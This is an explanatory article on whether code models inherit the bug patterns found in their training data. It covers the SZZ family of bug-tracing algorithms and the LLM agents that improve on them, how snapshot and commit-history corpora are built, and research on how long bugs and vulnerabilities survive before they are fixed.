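# Do code models inherit the error patterns of the human commits they learned from?

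## What do code models learn from, and what would inheriting a human error mean?

A code model is a language model that learned to write programs from existing programs. Most of those programs come from public repositories, chiefly on GitHub, which store programs along with the history of their changes. That history includes mistakes, some of which programmers later found and fixed and others that nobody has noticed. Because a model first learns by imitating code, it may pick up the mistakes too. This is hard to test, partly because "inherit" can mean several things, and partly because researchers variously count errors per line, per commit or per place chosen because errors are likely there, so their numbers aren't comparable.

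### One file, three commits

Programmers record the history of their code with a version control system, nearly always git. A commit records one change to a repository: the changed lines, an author, a date and a short message. Each commit that changes a file creates a new file version (a "blob" in git), which is the exact contents of the file at that moment. Git identifies it by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, so changing a single character gives a different hash.

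In an invented example, a web shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. In March a programmer commits the first version of `shipping.py`, with the line `free = total > 50`. This is the bug-introducing commit, because customers are now charged for delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros. In June a colleague adds express delivery further down the file. This second version has a new hash but still contains the bug. In November, after a customer complains, a third commit with the message "Fix free delivery at exactly 50" changes `>` to `>=`. This is the bug-fixing commit, and the old and new versions of the line form a bug-fix pair. The bug's lifetime was eight months, or two commits, and two of the three file versions contain it.

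Nobody knew the March commit was bad when it was made. Such commits are labeled later by working back from the fix, using a family of algorithms called SZZ. This requires finding the fix first. In *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, Karampatsis and Sutton (2019) looked for fixes by searching the commit messages of 1,000 popular Java projects for ten words such as "bug", "fix" and "mistake". They checked a sample of 100 commits and found that the rule was right 94% of the time. The search would have missed the November fix if the programmer had written "Update shipping.py" as the commit message.

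The delivery bug is what Karampatsis and Sutton call a "simple, stupid bug", or SStuB. In a SStuB, one statement is wrong, the code compiles before and after the repair, and the repair matches one of 16 templates, such as changing an operator, changing a variable or swapping two arguments. They collected 63,923 SStuBs. These bugs are obvious only in hindsight. SpotBugs, a popular tool that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, flagged about 12% of them, in a setting that also produced more than 200 million warnings.

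A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. Each known vulnerability gets a CVE number. For example, Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is CVE-2014-0160. Each kind of weakness gets a CWE number, so SQL injection, where text that a visitor types can run as a database command, is CWE-89 in any program.

Many bugs never get a fixing commit. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of 8-billion-parameter code models, includes a neat, well-commented Python script that is supposed to turn a temperature into a word. One of its conditions requires a number to be both below 0 and above 1, so the script can never print "Freezing". A filter that checks for tidiness would accept this script, and a search for commits that mention a fix would find nothing.

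### Snapshots and histories

Which of the three versions of `shipping.py` a model learns from depends on how its training set was built. A snapshot corpus holds one version of each repository. The Stack v2, the best-known open example, takes only the latest commit on each repository's main branch from a September 2023 copy of the Software Heritage archive (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). A snapshot taken in August would have included the delivery bug, while one taken in December would have included only the repaired line. Its successor, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, is a snapshot of 224 million repositories as they stood in August 2025, and its training portion has about 4.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word, part of a word, or a symbol).

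A history corpus includes many past versions or commits of each repository. *Seed-Coder* describes 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories, which make up roughly 100 billion tokens of a 6-trillion-token corpus. Each training example gives the commit message and some of the code from before the commit, and the model has to predict which files change and how. If `shipping.py` were in this corpus, the model would train on both the March commit that introduced the bug and the November commit that fixed it. The correct prediction would be `>` for March and replacing `>` with `>=` for November, and nothing in the format would mark the March commit as a mistake.

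Training on whole past files would be different again. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) follows a file through 30 versions, in which a bug fix added in version 22 remains through version 30. If the bug came in with version 5, it would be in 17 versions and the fix in nine, so a corpus of every version would contain the error almost twice as often as the repair. This is the extreme case, because Chopra found that every published recipe uses only a subset of a repository's full history. In a random sample of 306 repositories, a typical full history held 19 times as much text as the current code. Chopra did not train a model to test the effect of this repetition.

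In practice, the two sorts of corpus overlap. StarCoder2, the model family that Lozhkov and colleagues trained on The Stack v2, learned mostly from a snapshot of code, but its training data also included pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes into a project) along with the changed lines.

The word "human" also needs qualifying, because AI agents now write some of the code on GitHub. The AIDev dataset, which *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) draws on, contains 2.7 million pull requests that AI coding agents wrote up to November 2025. However, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a finding that most GitHub repositories still show no trace of such agents. Treating the code in The Stack v2 as human work is a fair approximation because its cutoff is 2023, but the approximation gets worse with each later crawl.

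### What the training does with the code

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model gets the beginning of a file and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss is the sum, over all positions, of −log P(actual token | the tokens before it), and training adjusts the model to reduce that sum. After `free = total`, the actual token in the March version is `>`, so training raises the probability of `>`. The loss measures how well the model predicts what somebody typed, regardless of whether the code is correct.

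Later stages add other signals. Developers train the model on instructions with good answers, and often on pairs of answers where one is better. By 2026 many also include a stage called midtraining between pretraining and instruction tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one at NVIDIA that uses 12.1 million merged pull requests, plus documents that show a file's changes commit by commit from its first state to its last. The paper lists GLM-5, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Kimi-Dev among the models with a comparable stage. Commit history has therefore become a larger part of what coding models learn from, but "merged" means only that a maintainer accepted the change, so the March commit would count as merged.

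Another stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a program scores the result. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and some of its tasks come from public pull requests. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes two kinds of test. Some must go from failing to passing, which shows that the model solved the problem, and others must keep passing, which shows that it broke nothing else. This is the only stage that can penalize code for being wrong, and it does so only when a test exposes the error. Unless a test covers an order of exactly 50 euros, `>` earns the same reward as `>=`.

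The older experiments that test most directly whether a model repeats bugs from its data mostly use small models that have only been pretrained. The leading models of late 2026 have also been through the later stages of training, so these results are a better guide to what models learn in pretraining than to what remains after those stages.

### Three things "inherit" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a model inherits an error by copying it, writing a particular bug because that bug was in its training data. A match alone is poor evidence of copying, since a line as short as `free = total > 50` could arise in many ways. A long match with an odd detail, such as a misspelt variable name, is better evidence. Strong evidence would come from comparing cases where a given piece of code was in the training data with cases where it wasn't.

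In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) sorted 16,899 SStuBs by whether The Stack v2 contained the buggy version, the repaired version, both or neither. They then had small open models continue the code from just before the bug. The models reproduced the bug most often when only the buggy version was in the data, as we would expect if they were copying. But they also wrote the bug more often than the fix when neither version was in the data, which copying that snippet cannot explain.

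Rate matching concerns how often a model makes each kind of error, regardless of which files contained it. Suppose 3 in 100 database queries in the training data are open to SQL injection. If the model matches rates, about 3 in 100 of the queries it writes will be too, even in programs that resemble nothing it trained on. For vulnerabilities, then, copying concerns a specific flaw (a CVE), and rate matching concerns a type of weakness (a CWE). *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a model can pick up a habit without copying code. In its example, an obsolete Python library appears in a training snippet about the weather and again in generated code about share prices.

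Finding that 3% of queries are vulnerable in both the training data and the model's output would not show that the model inherited the error, because the two rates could match by coincidence. A convincing experiment would train otherwise identical models on data with, say, 3%, 10% and 30% of vulnerable queries and check whether the rate in the output changes accordingly. It would also have to hold the sampling temperature fixed, because this setting affects how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. He and colleagues reviewed 114 papers on flawed training data and flawed output, and they note that few studies isolate one property of the data while keeping the model and its settings constant.

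The remaining possibility, shared difficulty, does not require faulty training data. People confuse `>` with `>=` because the nearby code often does not show whether the boundary value is included. In the shop example, that information is in the terms of sale. A model that sees only the nearby code is in the same position as a hurried programmer and may well make the same mistake. If shared difficulty is the cause, the errors should persist even when the training set contains no examples of them, and they should become rarer when the prompt supplies the missing fact.

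The cases where Al-Kaswan and colleagues found neither version in the data are evidence against copying. They do not distinguish rate matching from shared difficulty, because a model trained without this comparison may still have been trained on thousands of others with the same mistake. Distinguishing the two requires changing how common the error is in the data while keeping the tasks equally hard. All three explanations can be true of one model. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because deleting known-buggy file versions would stop copying but might do almost nothing about shared difficulty.

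Sorting bugs by exposure requires access to a model's training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that only two of the 50 top models on the coding benchmark EvalPlus in October 2025 had open data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. The developers of the strongest models of late 2026 keep their data private, so outsiders cannot run the test on them.

### Errors per what?

A base rate is how often an error occurs in a stated population, and it depends mostly on which population is chosen. Karampatsis and Sutton report enough counts to calculate four base rates from the same 63,923 SStuBs.

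| Population | SStuBs |
|---|---|
| Lines in the projects' final snapshots | about 1 per 1,600 |
| Lines ever added or deleted | about 1 per 20,000 |
| Commits whose message looked like a bug fix | about 7 per 100 |
| Those bug-fixing commits that changed only single statements | about 3 per 4 |

(The line rates are a little shaky. The paper's introduction attaches the figure of 1,600 to a smaller dataset of 100 projects, its results section to the full 1,000.)

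None of these figures is the chance that a line in a snapshot is wrong. The collection contains only SStuBs that somebody had already fixed, so it counts bugs that are gone from the final snapshot and misses any that nobody has found. The commit rows count repairs, so they don't give the chance that an ordinary commit introduces a bug either. The same rate sounds much worse when given per function. If functions had 20 lines and bugs were evenly spread, 1 bug per 1,600 lines would mean a bug in 1 function in 80.

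Error rates can also be measured per error-prone site. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) took 16,899 places where a programmer had written a SStuB, gave OpenAI's Codex and other models of that time the code up to that point, and checked whether the continuation matched the known bug or the known fix. The models produced the bug up to twice as often as the fix. Because Jesse and colleagues chose these places for their errors, the human error rate there is 100%, though a different programmer, or the same one on a better day, would have got many of them right. Comparing the models' results with the 1 in 1,600 figure therefore doesn't show that models are far worse than people. The two-to-one ratio also leaves out every completion that matched neither version, so it does not mean that two thirds of what the models wrote was buggy.

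A test of rate matching has to use the same denominator for the training data and the model's output. For example, it could compare the share of database queries open to injection in each.

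## How reliably can a bug be traced to the commit that introduced it?

A fix shows where a bug was, and version history shows which commit last changed the code there. In 2005 Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller combined the two in an algorithm now called SZZ, after their initials. It became the standard tool for tracing bugs to commits. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, cite a review of 187 papers on its use. But SZZ is not very accurate. When researchers checked the original version against developers' own records, more than half of the commits it identified had not introduced the bug. AI agents did much better in 2026, at least when they started from a genuine fix.

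### From the fix back to the bug

The algorithm works in four steps.

1. Find the bug-fixing commits. The 2005 version looks for a number in the commit message and checks whether the project's issue tracker, the database where people report bugs, has a report with that number. It also requires some supporting evidence, such as a match between the commit's author and the person responsible for the report. Other researchers, Karampatsis and Sutton among them, simply search the messages for keywords.
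2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. Run `git blame` on the file as it stood just before the fix. For each line, this command gives the last commit that touched it. Those commits are the candidates.
4. Filter the candidates. A commit made after someone reported the bug can't have caused it, so the algorithm normally drops it. The 2005 version keeps a late commit if it was itself an attempted fix, or if it introduced some other bug.

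The delivery bug in `shipping.py` is easy to trace. The November fix replaces `free = total > 50` with `free = total >= 50`. Running `git blame` on the version just before the fix shows that the old line dates from March. The June commit changed only lines further down, so it isn't a candidate. The customer complained after March, so the filter keeps the March commit, and SZZ correctly identifies it as the source of the bug.

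Now suppose a colleague ran a formatter in August that replaced every tab in the file with four spaces. The line still does the same thing, but git counts it as changed, so `git blame` returns the August commit. The filter doesn't remove that commit because it came before the autumn complaint. SZZ therefore identifies the harmless August commit instead of the March one, and the eight-month-old bug appears to be three months old.

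Some uses of bug data require only finding the commit that fixed the bug. The file version just before that commit contains the bug no matter who wrote it, so anyone who collects bug-fix pairs, as Karampatsis and Sutton did, doesn't need to trace the bug to its origin. Tracing is necessary for finding out who wrote a bug, how long it lasted and which older file versions contain it.

### Where the tracing goes wrong

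SZZ often makes mistakes in its first step, identifying the commits that fixed bugs. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, applied its rules to 38 Apache Software Foundation projects and checked by hand what the commits and bug reports were about. Only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes actually fixed a bug, and it missed about a fifth of the real fixes. One cause was mislabeled reports. For every 100 reports correctly labeled "bug", another 74 with that label were really feature requests, documentation changes or the like. SZZ also mistook stray numbers in commit messages for references to bug reports. In the Apache Nutch project, a core developer once filed a test report with the number 1, so every commit by that developer with a 1 in its message would count as a fix.

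Karampatsis and Sutton's keyword search did far better, at 94%, but on different projects, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of a bug. Herbold and colleagues excluded improvements that developers had filed as bugs, and a commit message containing the word "fix" may well refer to such an improvement.

Even a commit that does fix a bug often includes unrelated changes. A programmer who repairs the delivery rule might also reword a comment and update a test in the same commit, and SZZ will trace those lines too. Herbold and colleagues cite a manual check in which about 64% of the file changes in bug-fixing commits had nothing to do with the bug. Nearly half of these only added code, which SZZ skips. They estimate that SZZ would still wrongly mark about a third of the files in bug-fixing commits as buggy.

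Refactoring, which changes the structure of code but not its behavior, can make `git blame` point to the wrong commit, just as reformatting does. If the colleague had renamed `total` to `order_total` in August, SZZ would trace the delivery bug to the renaming.

SZZ can't trace a fix that only adds lines, because new lines have no earlier history. If the shop's program crashed on an empty basket because nobody had written a check for that case, the fix would be to add one, and SZZ would have nothing to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that 17.5% of bug fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, only add lines. Other fixes add the necessary line but also change an unrelated one, which is worse because SZZ then gives a wrong answer instead of none. Rosa and colleagues describe an example from a small project called snake,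 where a programmer had simplified a condition and lost an `else` branch. The fix restored the branch but also deleted two lines unrelated to the bug, and SZZ traces those two lines.

The mistake may also have come from a change to a different file. One Linux commit changed a constant shared by several files, which then each had to convert units. The developer overlooked one file, and a later fix added the conversion there. Running `git blame` on that file can't identify the original commit, which never touched it.

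### What the variants repair

Most later versions of SZZ keep the basic method and try to ignore misleading changes.

| Variant | What it adds |
|---|---|
| AG-SZZ (2006) | Ignores changes to formatting, blank lines and comments, and keeps better track of lines that move |
| L-SZZ and R-SZZ (2014) | Build on AG-SZZ but report only one candidate: the commit that changed the most lines (L) or the most recent one (R) |
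| MA-SZZ (2017) | Builds on AG-SZZ and also ignores commits that don't change the source code itself, such as merges of two branches or changes to file permissions |
| RA-SZZ (2018) | Builds on MA-SZZ and also ignores refactoring, in Java only |
| V-SZZ (2022) | Traces vulnerabilities, following a line back through repeated edits to the earliest commit instead of stopping at the latest |

AG-SZZ would solve the August formatting problem but not the renaming problem. RA-SZZ was made to handle renaming, but its refactoring detector works only on Java, and `shipping.py` is in Python. V-SZZ traces code back to its first version because vulnerabilities are often present from the start. For an ordinary bug introduced by a later edit, it would identify a commit that is too early.

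Every variant in the table starts from deleted or changed lines, so none helps with a fix that only adds lines. A few researchers have tried tracing the lines around the addition. This finds more of the right commits but also more wrong ones, since most of the surrounding code is usually correct.

### How often SZZ is right

Testing SZZ requires knowing which commit introduced each bug, and people unfamiliar with the code are poor judges of that. Rosa and colleagues relied instead on the developers who had fixed the bugs. They searched 19.6 million GitHub commits for messages such as "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d", where "e58f75d" is the start of a commit's hash. Two reviewers read each of the 3,585 hits and kept 1,930, of which 1,115 were in the eight programming languages that the researchers' tools supported. Only 212 of the 1,930 fixes mentioned a bug report, so the 2005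 rule for finding fixes would have missed most of them.

Lyu and colleagues had a much larger source. Since October 2013, Linux developers have marked fixes with a line that begins "Fixes:" and gives the hash of the bug-introducing commit. By November 2022 there were 76,046 of these fixes. The researchers checked a random sample of 383 and judged that the line clearly pointed to the cause of the bug in 81% of them. Some of the rest pointed to an earlier failed repair, or to a commit that had added a feature without causing the bug.

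In the table below, precision is the share of commits flagged by SZZ that the developers also named. Recall is the share of commits named by the developers that SZZ also flagged.

| Variant | GitHub precision | GitHub recall | Linux precision | Linux recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
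| L-SZZ | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| R-SZZ | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The GitHub and Linux figures come from different bugs, and the two groups averaged their results differently, so only comparisons within a column are fair. The original SZZ finds the most bug-introducing commits but also reports many wrong ones. AG-SZZ's filter improves precision on the GitHub fixes but not on the Linux ones, and MA-SZZ does slightly worse than the original on every measure. R-SZZ has the best precision in both tests, mainly because it reports only one commit per fix. One is usually the right number, since 96% of the Linux fixes list a single bug-introducing commit. RA-SZZ could run only on the 80 Java fixes in the GitHub set, where it reached a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.45. Rosa and colleagues found this surprising because RA-SZZ does so much to avoid false alarms.

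The GitHub test may overstate SZZ's accuracy because it includes only fixes whose developers had identified the responsible commit, and presumably some of them did so with `git blame`. The Linux test covers a much larger share of one project's fixes, and Lyu and colleagues categorized the original algorithm's outcomes.

| Outcome in Linux | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Found every bug-introducing commit | 57.7% |
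| Found some but not all | 1.3% |
| Failed: the fix only added lines | 17.5% |
| Failed: the bug-introducing commit only deleted lines | 0.5% |
| Failed: it was further back in the history of the same lines | 4.1% |
| Failed: it was elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.6% |
| Failed: it was elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.2% |
| Failed: it was in another file | 7.2% |

The first row is a generous count of SZZ's successes, because SZZ may have picked out wrong commits as well as the right one. Filtering out formatting changes and merges gained little because most of the failures have little to do with either. Leaving out fixes that only add lines raises the original SZZ's recall from 0.58 to 0.70.

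Both tests also ran SZZ on fixes already known to be genuine. In practice, errors in identifying fixes compound with errors in tracing them. If half the supposed fixes fix nothing, as in the Apache projects, and about 40% of the commits traced from real fixes are right, only about one label in five would be correct. This rough estimate mixes figures from different projects, but it suggests that if plain SZZ were used to filter training data, most of the commits it removed would be harmless.

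Researchers have still used these labels widely, mainly to build defect predictors, which are programs that estimate where bugs are likely to be. In August 2019, Herbold and colleagues listed 15 public datasets for defect prediction, 8 of which were built using SZZ. For five of those eight, researchers used SZZ only to find fixes, then marked a file in a release as defective if someone reported a bug in it within the next six months. For every file that this method marks correctly, it misses two defective files and wrongly marks one or two others (the paper gives both figures).

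How much harm these errors do is less clear. Herbold and colleagues found that wrong labels in the training data made no significant difference to the predictors, while wrong labels in the test data could change the results a lot. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) cites a study of three SZZ variants in which only AG-SZZ's errors significantly reduced a predictor's accuracy. None of this work examined language models that write code.

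### Agents that search the history

Programmers tracing a bug use `git blame`, but they also read the commit message, search for function names and look in other files. In 2023 and early 2024, Lyu and colleagues sought this kind of help from GPT-4 by pasting commit messages and code into a chat window. For bugs that came from another file, it led them to the right commit only 8% of the time. An AI agent, a language model that can run commands and act on the results, can do the searching itself.

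*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) presents two such agents. The first, SZZ-Agent, shows the model the candidates from ordinary SZZ. If there are none, or if the model rejects them all, it runs a binary search through the history of the files that the fix touched. The model looks at a version from the middle of the history, judges whether the bug is already there, and moves on to the earlier or later half. Testing showed that the binary search was unnecessary. The second agent, Simple-SZZ-Agent, skips it and asks the model to pick one commit from all those that ever touched the files, sometimes more than a thousand.

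F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R), is high only if both are high. On 200 Linux fixes, the original SZZ had an F1 of 0.54 and V-SZZ 0.49. LLM4SZZ, a 2025 method that asks a language model to assess candidates in a fixed sequence of steps, scored 0.64. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, SZZ-Agent reached 0.77 and Simple-SZZ-Agent 0.81. Small differences between these scores mean little. R-SZZ scored 0.47 here, below the original, although it came out ahead on the full Linux dataset. The agents' lead is much larger, and the better model doesn't explain it, since LLM4SZZ scored only 0.65 with Claude Opus 4.5.

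Because Linux is public, the model might have memorized the answers. Risse and Böhme removed the "Fixes:" lines from the commit messages and ran another test on 100 fixes published between September 2025 and January 2026, after the model's training data ended. SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 and Simple-SZZ-Agent 0.82, so memorized labels can't account for the results. The best combination of model and agent program, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the open-source OpenHands, scored 0.86 and cost $0.38 per fix.

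The simple version works because the model searches for a short string from the fix or its message, typically about 20 characters, instead of reading every commit. One fix replaced a call to `fsleep()` in a place where the kernel must not sleep. The model searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. The same method can handle fixes that only add lines. When one such fix added a missing check involving a function, the model searched for the function's name and found the commit that had introduced it. Commit messages help but aren't essential, since SZZ-Agent's score fell from 0.81 to 0.73 without them. This suggests the method could still work in projects where a typical message is "Update shipping.py", once someone has recognized the commit as a fix.

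Simple-SZZ-Agent found the right commit for 87 of the 100 recent fixes. In four of the 13 failures, the bug came from a file that the fix hadn't touched, so the right commit wasn't among the choices. In three others, the Linux developers' label looked doubtful, so the agent could score much closer to 1 on this data only by copying the labelers' mistakes.

Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSZZ*, let the model search the whole repository. Their agent runs on OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5-mini and has five search tools built on git. On 1,500 Linux fixes, it reached a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.71, against 0.45 and 0.58 for the original SZZ. It found 64% of the bug-introducing commits when the fix only added lines (LLM4SZZ found 40%) and 43% when the bug came from another file (LLM4SZZ found 16%). These results don't show whether AgentSZZ or SZZ-Agent is better, because the two groups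 used different samples and scored them differently. Even LLM4SZZ, which appears in both papers, has an F1 of 0.59 in one and 0.64 in the other.

When AgentSZZ is wrong, it has usually stopped tracing back too early. In 24 of the 50 errors that Lyu and colleagues examined, it chose a nearby, plausible commit that came after the one that introduced the bug, and in another 11 it chose a later follow-up change or refactoring. Its reported confidence was high in 40 of the 50, so discarding its less confident answers would remove few of the errors.

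The gains are less consistent for vulnerabilities. *MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. Some identify the cause from the CVE description and the fix, others choose the relevant lines, and another steps back through the history until the vulnerability is no longer there. One example is a fix to Apache Syncope that changed five files, although the flaw was in a single line. Tracing every change in that fix would have led mostly to commits unrelated to the flaw. The faulty line listed the fields that users may not search by, but it left out the answers to security questions, so an attacker could work them out from search results.

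On 100 vulnerabilities in C and C++, MAS-SZZ had an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for V-SZZ. V-SZZ did much better on these vulnerabilities than on ordinary Linux bugs. On 69 Java vulnerabilities, MAS-SZZ scored 0.58 and the original SZZ scored 0.57. MAS-SZZ was much better than earlier tools only on another set of 100 Java vulnerabilities, where it scored a still poor 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier tool.

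An overall score doesn't show which situations a tool can handle. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 small artificial repositories, each with a known answer, and tested four existing tools, none of them an AI agent, in nine configurations. One tool, PyDriller, passed 161, and a rule that always answers "the second commit" passed 160. Despite the similar totals, they passed only 97 of the same repositories, so PyDriller isn't just guessing the second commit.

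The artificial histories also isolate types of failure that occur together in real projects. Seventeen of them contain bugs of omission or deletion, and no configuration passed any of these. In the 14 where the fix only adds code, no tool identified any commit. Tracing individual symbols instead of whole lines gained 31 passes and lost 23. In one scenario, one commit introduces a wrong `>` and a later commit introduces a wrong `<` on the same line. Line-by-line tracing finds only the later commit, while symbol-by-symbol tracing finds both. But when a fix turns `return locked;` into `return !locked;`, the only changed symbol is the added `!`, so symbol-by-symbol tracing has nothing to trace. Higo and colleagues chose the mix of scenarios themselves, so the pass rates don't predict accuracy on real projects.

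### Bugs that nobody has fixed

All of these tools, including the agents, need a bug fix to start from, so none could trace the bug in *Seed-Coder*'s temperature script. Running SZZ on the shop's repository in October would not have flagged the March commit.

Risse and Böhme suggest that agents might one day trace a bug from a crash report or a failing test instead of a fix. They haven't tried this, and the bug would still have to cause a visible failure first. So the commits in a training set that SZZ doesn't flag are unlabeled rather than clean, since many are fine but others contain bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

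## How long do bugs survive, and which ones does a training set catch?

A snapshot contains a bug only if somebody had written it by the snapshot date and nobody had fixed it yet. A bug that lasts five years is therefore much more likely to end up in a training set than one that lasts a month. Vulnerabilities in large projects typically last three or four years, while programmers fix many ordinary bugs within weeks. So compared with the errors people make, a training set heavily over-represents those that took a long time to find.

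### Three clocks

Published figures for how long bugs last range from a few days to several years, partly because researchers measure different intervals. One is the bug's lifetime, from its introduction to its fix, and only this interval determines which file versions contain the bug. Another is the time from the bug report to the fix. In the shop example, the lifetime was eight months, but the repair may have taken a week once the customer complained. For vulnerabilities, a third interval runs from the report to public disclosure, usually the publication of a CVE.

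Times from report to fix are short. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,946 Linux kernel bugs that developers fixed after reports from syzbot, a Google system that runs the kernel on generated inputs to find crashes. The median time to a fix was 55 days if the fault lay in a different part of the kernel from the crash, and 33 days otherwise. Neither figure includes reports that are still open, so the true times are longer. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) estimates that a typical vulnerability in packages for six programming languages went undetected for 218 weeks and then took 4.4 weeks to fix. On those figures, the problem was undisclosed for about 98% of the time before its fix.

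Disclosure can come long after the fix. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,951 vulnerabilities with traces on GitHub, such as a bug report or a commit. For 15.4% of them, the first trace appeared at least a year before the official disclosure. In a sample of 94 of these slow cases, the median time to a fix was 9 days, but the median time to disclosure was 619 days. Across the full set, three quarters of vulnerabilities were disclosed within 150 days of the first trace. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) found that developers had committed nearly 70% of security fixes before disclosure, and more than half at least a week before.

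This delay matters to anyone using CVE records to remove vulnerable code from a training set. The fix may have been in the repository for a year and a half before any record lists the old version as vulnerable.

### From introduction to fix

Measuring a bug's lifetime requires knowing when it was introduced, which has all the problems of SZZ. Li and Paxson instead estimated a lower bound. They collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, ran `git blame` on every line that a fix deleted or changed, and took the most recent date it returned. In half of the projects, the median lifetime was above 438 days. A third of all vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years, and one in the login system Kerberos had lasted more than 21.

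The method tends to underestimate lifetimes, by design. It gave lifetimes of less than ten days for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities. Li and Paxson read through these cases and found that someone had recently edited the same code for another reason. They also had to skip the 22.8% of fixes that only added lines.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, tried to estimate the actual lifetime. Their method also traces the lines next to any added code, and then averages the dates, giving more weight to commits that `git blame` returns more often:

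estimated introduction date = Σ bᵢdᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here dᵢ is the date of commit i and bᵢ is the number of times `git blame` returned it. Suppose a fix changes four lines, three of which date from 1 January and one from 100 days later. The average puts the bug's introduction 25 days after 1 January, while Li and Paxson's method would put it 100 days after.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested both methods on 1,171 vulnerabilities in Linux, the browser Chromium and the Apache web server for which people had already identified the responsible commits. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's method underestimated this by an average of 347 days, and the weighted average overestimated it by 117 days. Individual estimates were much worse, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the researchers report only averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities. The method can therefore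 estimate roughly how many vulnerabilities a snapshot contains, but it can't tell which file versions contain a particular one.

They then applied it to 11 large C and C++ projects with 5,436 vulnerabilities. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days and the median was 1,078. Project means ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

Even with perfect tracing, the start of a bug's lifetime is partly a matter of definition. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, it takes at least four commits on average to introduce a vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first responsible commit to the last fixing commit, so the lifetime they measure can include time when the bug was absent. One Linux vulnerability entered the code in 2015, and about a year later somebody accidentally removed it while cleaning up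 code. It returned six months after that, and a proper fix followed within a month. By their definition it lasted about 19 months, but a snapshot from the six-month gap wouldn't contain it.

Other researchers use release dates instead of `git blame`. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied the encryption libraries OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Mozilla NSS. For 201 vulnerabilities, the median time between the first affected release and the repaired release was 4.18 years. Both release dates are later than the corresponding commit dates, because code usually stays in the repository for a while before a release.

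Release dates can also give misleading bug lifetimes, because many vulnerability reports say that a flaw affects "version X and before" when nobody has checked how far back it goes. Blessing and colleagues found that this wording is almost always wrong if read literally, and they left out projects that habitually use it. GitHub read it literally, counting from the oldest version that might be affected, and acknowledges in a footnote that its figure of 218 weeks to discovery "likely skews long".

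The Linux kernel's CVE records now provide more direct evidence, because they identify the commit that introduced each bug. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) used these records to find that the vulnerabilities fixed each year from 2022 to 2025 had a median age of 3.1 to 3.4 years.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | Latest earlier change to the repaired lines | Fix | 1.2 years |
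| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Estimated introduction | Fix | 3.0 years |
| Beale (Linux, 2022–25) | Commit named in the CVE record | Fix | 3.1 to 3.4 years |
| Blessing and colleagues | Release of the first affected version | Release of the repaired version | 4.2 years |
| GitHub | Release of the oldest possibly affected version | Disclosure | 4.2 years |

Given the known direction of the errors, a median lifetime of about three years seems reasonable for vulnerabilities that people eventually find in large C and C++ projects. The evidence for other languages is thinner, and much of it comes from GitHub's method, which inflates lifetimes.

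Studies disagree somewhat on whether a vulnerability's type affects how long it survives. Li and Paxson found a median lifespan of 230 days for SQL injection and 781 for buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found differences between types when they pooled their projects, but the differences were not significant within Linux, Chromium or Firefox alone. They attribute the pooled differences to some types being more common in projects where everything takes longer to fix. Even if buffer overflows last longer only because of the projects they occur in, a training set built from a snapshot of code will still contain more of them.

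### Ordinary bugs

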